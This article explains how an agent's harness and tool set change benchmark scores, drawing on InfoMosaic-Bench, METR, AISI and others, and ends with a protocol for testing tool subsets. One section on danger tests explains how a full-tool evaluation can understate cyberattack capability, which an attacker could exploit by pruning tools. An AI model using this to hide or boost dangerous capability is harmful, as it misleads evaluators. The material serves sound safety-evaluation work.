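This robot does worse with the third room, even though an ideal robot could do better with it. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Their result is about optimal policies, so it doesn't imply that a robot like this one would benefit from the extra door.

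### A score belongs to a model and a harness

A test score measures a model together with its harness. The most a model can do on a test is the highest score it can get with any harness, which may not be the score it gets with every tool enabled.

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on questions that require information from several sources. The model had either web search alone or specialized tools for the subject, such as a medical database.

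| Subject | Web search only (percent correct) | Specialized tools (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 32.6 | 40.0 |
| Video | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| Web | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Medicine and biology | 53.1 | 43.4 |
| Finance | 41.0 | 30.0 |
| Several subjects at once | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| All questions | 38.2 | 38.6 |

The overall scores suggest that the choice of tools hardly matters, but this is because gains in some subjects cancelled out losses in others. If GPT-5 had used the better set for each subject, it would have answered about 42 percent of the questions correctly. (The optimizer's curse makes this figure slightly too generous.)

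On single-subject questions, the specialized tools *replaced* web search, so the lower scores in medicine and finance don't show that adding tools did harm. Agents had all the tools at once only on questions that covered several subjects, where the score fell by just two questions out of 103. Du and colleagues also found that agents picked the wrong tool much more often in finance and on the multi-subject questions, which had the largest tool sets.

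### Marginal tool utility

A developer who suspects that a tool is doing harm can remove it and run the test again, but this is expensive when there are many tools. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a way to get some of the same information from records of past runs. They define the *marginal tool utility* of the i-th tool call in a run as:

P(success, given calls 1 to i) − P(success, given calls 1 to i − 1)

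One could estimate these probabilities by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the call. Iskandar and Gamez used a method that needs less computation: they had GPT-5.4 read the record up to each point and judge whether the call had made success more likely. A tool's total is the number of its calls judged to have made success more likely, minus the number judged not to have.

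The researchers tried this on 25 tasks in which an agent has to repair faulty software. Besides its basic tools for reading and changing code, the agent could consult the software's logs, the developers' discussions and their list of planned work. The judge gave the logs a positive total and the other two sources negative ones. With GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the logs scored +25, the discussions −35 and the list of planned work −30. The researchers then removed tools to see whether the results agreed with the judge's totals.

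| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 of 25 (0.32) | 9 of 25 (0.36) |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 (0.36) | 9 of 25 (0.36) |
| None | 6 of 25 (0.24) | 5 of 25 (0.20) |

The pattern fits the judge's totals, but the first two scores for GPT-5.3-Codex differ by a single task. With 25 independent runs per tool set, the true difference would have to be nearly 40 percentage points for a tester to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Iskandar and Gamez ran each set of tasks twice and got consistent results, which helps, but even removing the logs lowered the score by only three or four tasks.

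The clearest benefit of removing the two unhelpful sources was that GPT-5.3-Codex's total calls to its sources fell from 204 to 87. The average share of useful calls per run doubled from 36 to 72 percent. This improvement came from eliminating calls to the removed sources, not from better use of the logs. About two thirds of the agent's calls to the logs were useful both before and after the removal.

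The totals have two weaknesses as a guide to which tools to remove. They ignore how much each call helped, so if one call in five finds the fault and the other four find nothing, the tool gets −3 even though the agent would have failed without it. They also leave out the harm from a tool that the agent never calls, such as the context its definition takes up. The method is therefore better for choosing which tools to test removing than for deciding which to remove. Iskandar and Gamez also never removed a tool that can change anything, because they expected the agent to fail without such tools.

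### How far the harness moves scores

Evaluators often call the harness a *scaffold*, and they disagree about how much it matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the research group Epoch AI found that switching harness changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The benchmark has since become less informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the answers in training. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model.

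*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest difference. It tested five models in different harnesses on questions that require web research and reading files. One harness was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and a third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst.

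That figure excludes runs interrupted by a software defect. Counting them as failures halves the difference to 14 points. The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools. With the interrupted runs left out, Opus 4.7 had a larger gap on the harder questions than the two smaller Claude models, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points, so the effect varies between models of similar strength.

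Other comparisons found little difference. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7 percent of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

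But METR's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. In a separate note, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The records also show that a good harness can be wrong for the situation. Codex is built for working with a user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its run by offering to do more, even though there was no user.

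GitHub also found no difference beyond random variation when it compared Copilot's harness with Claude Code and Codex on five benchmarks. GitHub was testing its own product, but its result is consistent with METR's. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that mature programming harnesses have become about equally good, while simpler harnesses, or those built for other work, can still limit a model's performance.

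AISI has evidence for both parts of this claim. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside harnesses raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent in late 2024, but the gap had narrowed by the time of the report. On AISI's own cyber tasks, two weeks of work on a leading model's harness added nearly 10 percentage points. That work included giving the model wider access to tools, along with better instructions, so a poor score can also mean that a model has too few tools.

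The number of tokens an agent may use matters at least as much. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI defines the time horizon by an 80 percent success rate, not 50 percent.) This complicates any comparison of tool sets, because a large set uses more tokens and may do worse than a small one under a tight limit but better under a generous one.

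Evaluators sometimes accept a score that they know is too low. AISI tracks progress with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models released at different times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Epoch AI likewise considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. Scores from a simple or standard harness become misleading when they are used to judge the most that a model can do.

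### When a danger test understates the risk

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete at least half of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model completes 44 percent with all 40 of its tools and 53 percent with only eight of them. If the developer tests the model only with all 40 tools, it will release the model without the safeguards, and an attacker who can choose the tools can raise the completion rate to 53 percent by removing the other 32.

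The evidence that this could happen is indirect. GitHub's and Anthropic's agents did better with shorter tool lists, but those were ordinary tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, a harness with wider access to tools did better. Still, trying a few smaller tool sets adds little work to a test that could otherwise miss a dangerous capability.

The same reasoning applies to an agent with permission limits. If a company removes 32 of an agent's 40 tools, tests of the full version cover the worst case only for harm that requires one of the removed tools. For example, an agent that can't send email can't leak a file by email. But it may do better at everything it can still do, including things the company wouldn't want, so the company needs to test the restricted version as well.

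Which harness to test also depends on who might misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. The relevant score for a model that anyone can download is the best that a capable attacker could get with any harness. If the public can use an agent only through a company's product, the relevant score is the one the agent gets with that product's tools and limits, provided the limits hold.

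### A feasible protocol

Testing every combination of tools is impractical. With 40 tools, each either present or absent, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible tool sets. Testing one per second would take about 35,000 years.

A tester can instead sort the 40 tools into eight groups by function and try 12 sets:

- all 40 tools;
- all the tools except one group, for each of the eight groups;
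- a small core for searching, editing files and running commands;
- no tools, where the tasks allow it;
- the tools and permission limits of the planned deployment.

Removing one group at a time can miss important effects. If two groups both include a web search, removing either may change nothing, while removing both would make some tasks impossible. If the list is far too long, removing one group may not shorten it enough to help. The small core is included partly to catch these effects. Marginal tool utility shows which tools the agent keeps calling without result, which can suggest further sets to test.

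The tester should first change only the tools, keeping the model, instructions and token limit the same, so that any difference in score comes from the tools. The tester should then write instructions for each of the most promising sets of tools and raise the token limit until the score levels off. AISI's protocol adds general precautions, such as starting with a pilot study, checking that the agent's tools work, and recording negative as well as positive results.

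Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest score tends to overstate that set's true success rate. If 12 sets all have a true success rate of 50 percent and the tester runs each 100 times, the highest score will average about 58 percent. The tester therefore has to run the winning set again on new tasks and report that second score.

Detecting small differences takes many runs. If success rates are near 50 percent and the runs are independent, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference requires about 100 runs per tool set, while a 5-point difference requires about 1,600. At 50 million tokens per run, those 1,600 runs would use 80 billion tokens for each set. Comparing the sets on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, but most testers will still be able to detect only large effects.

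Even the best confirmed score is only a lower bound, since an untested set of options might do better. The score can also go out of date without any change to the model. If a user connects a new server or a developer rewrites some tool descriptions, the agent has a harness that the tester never measured.
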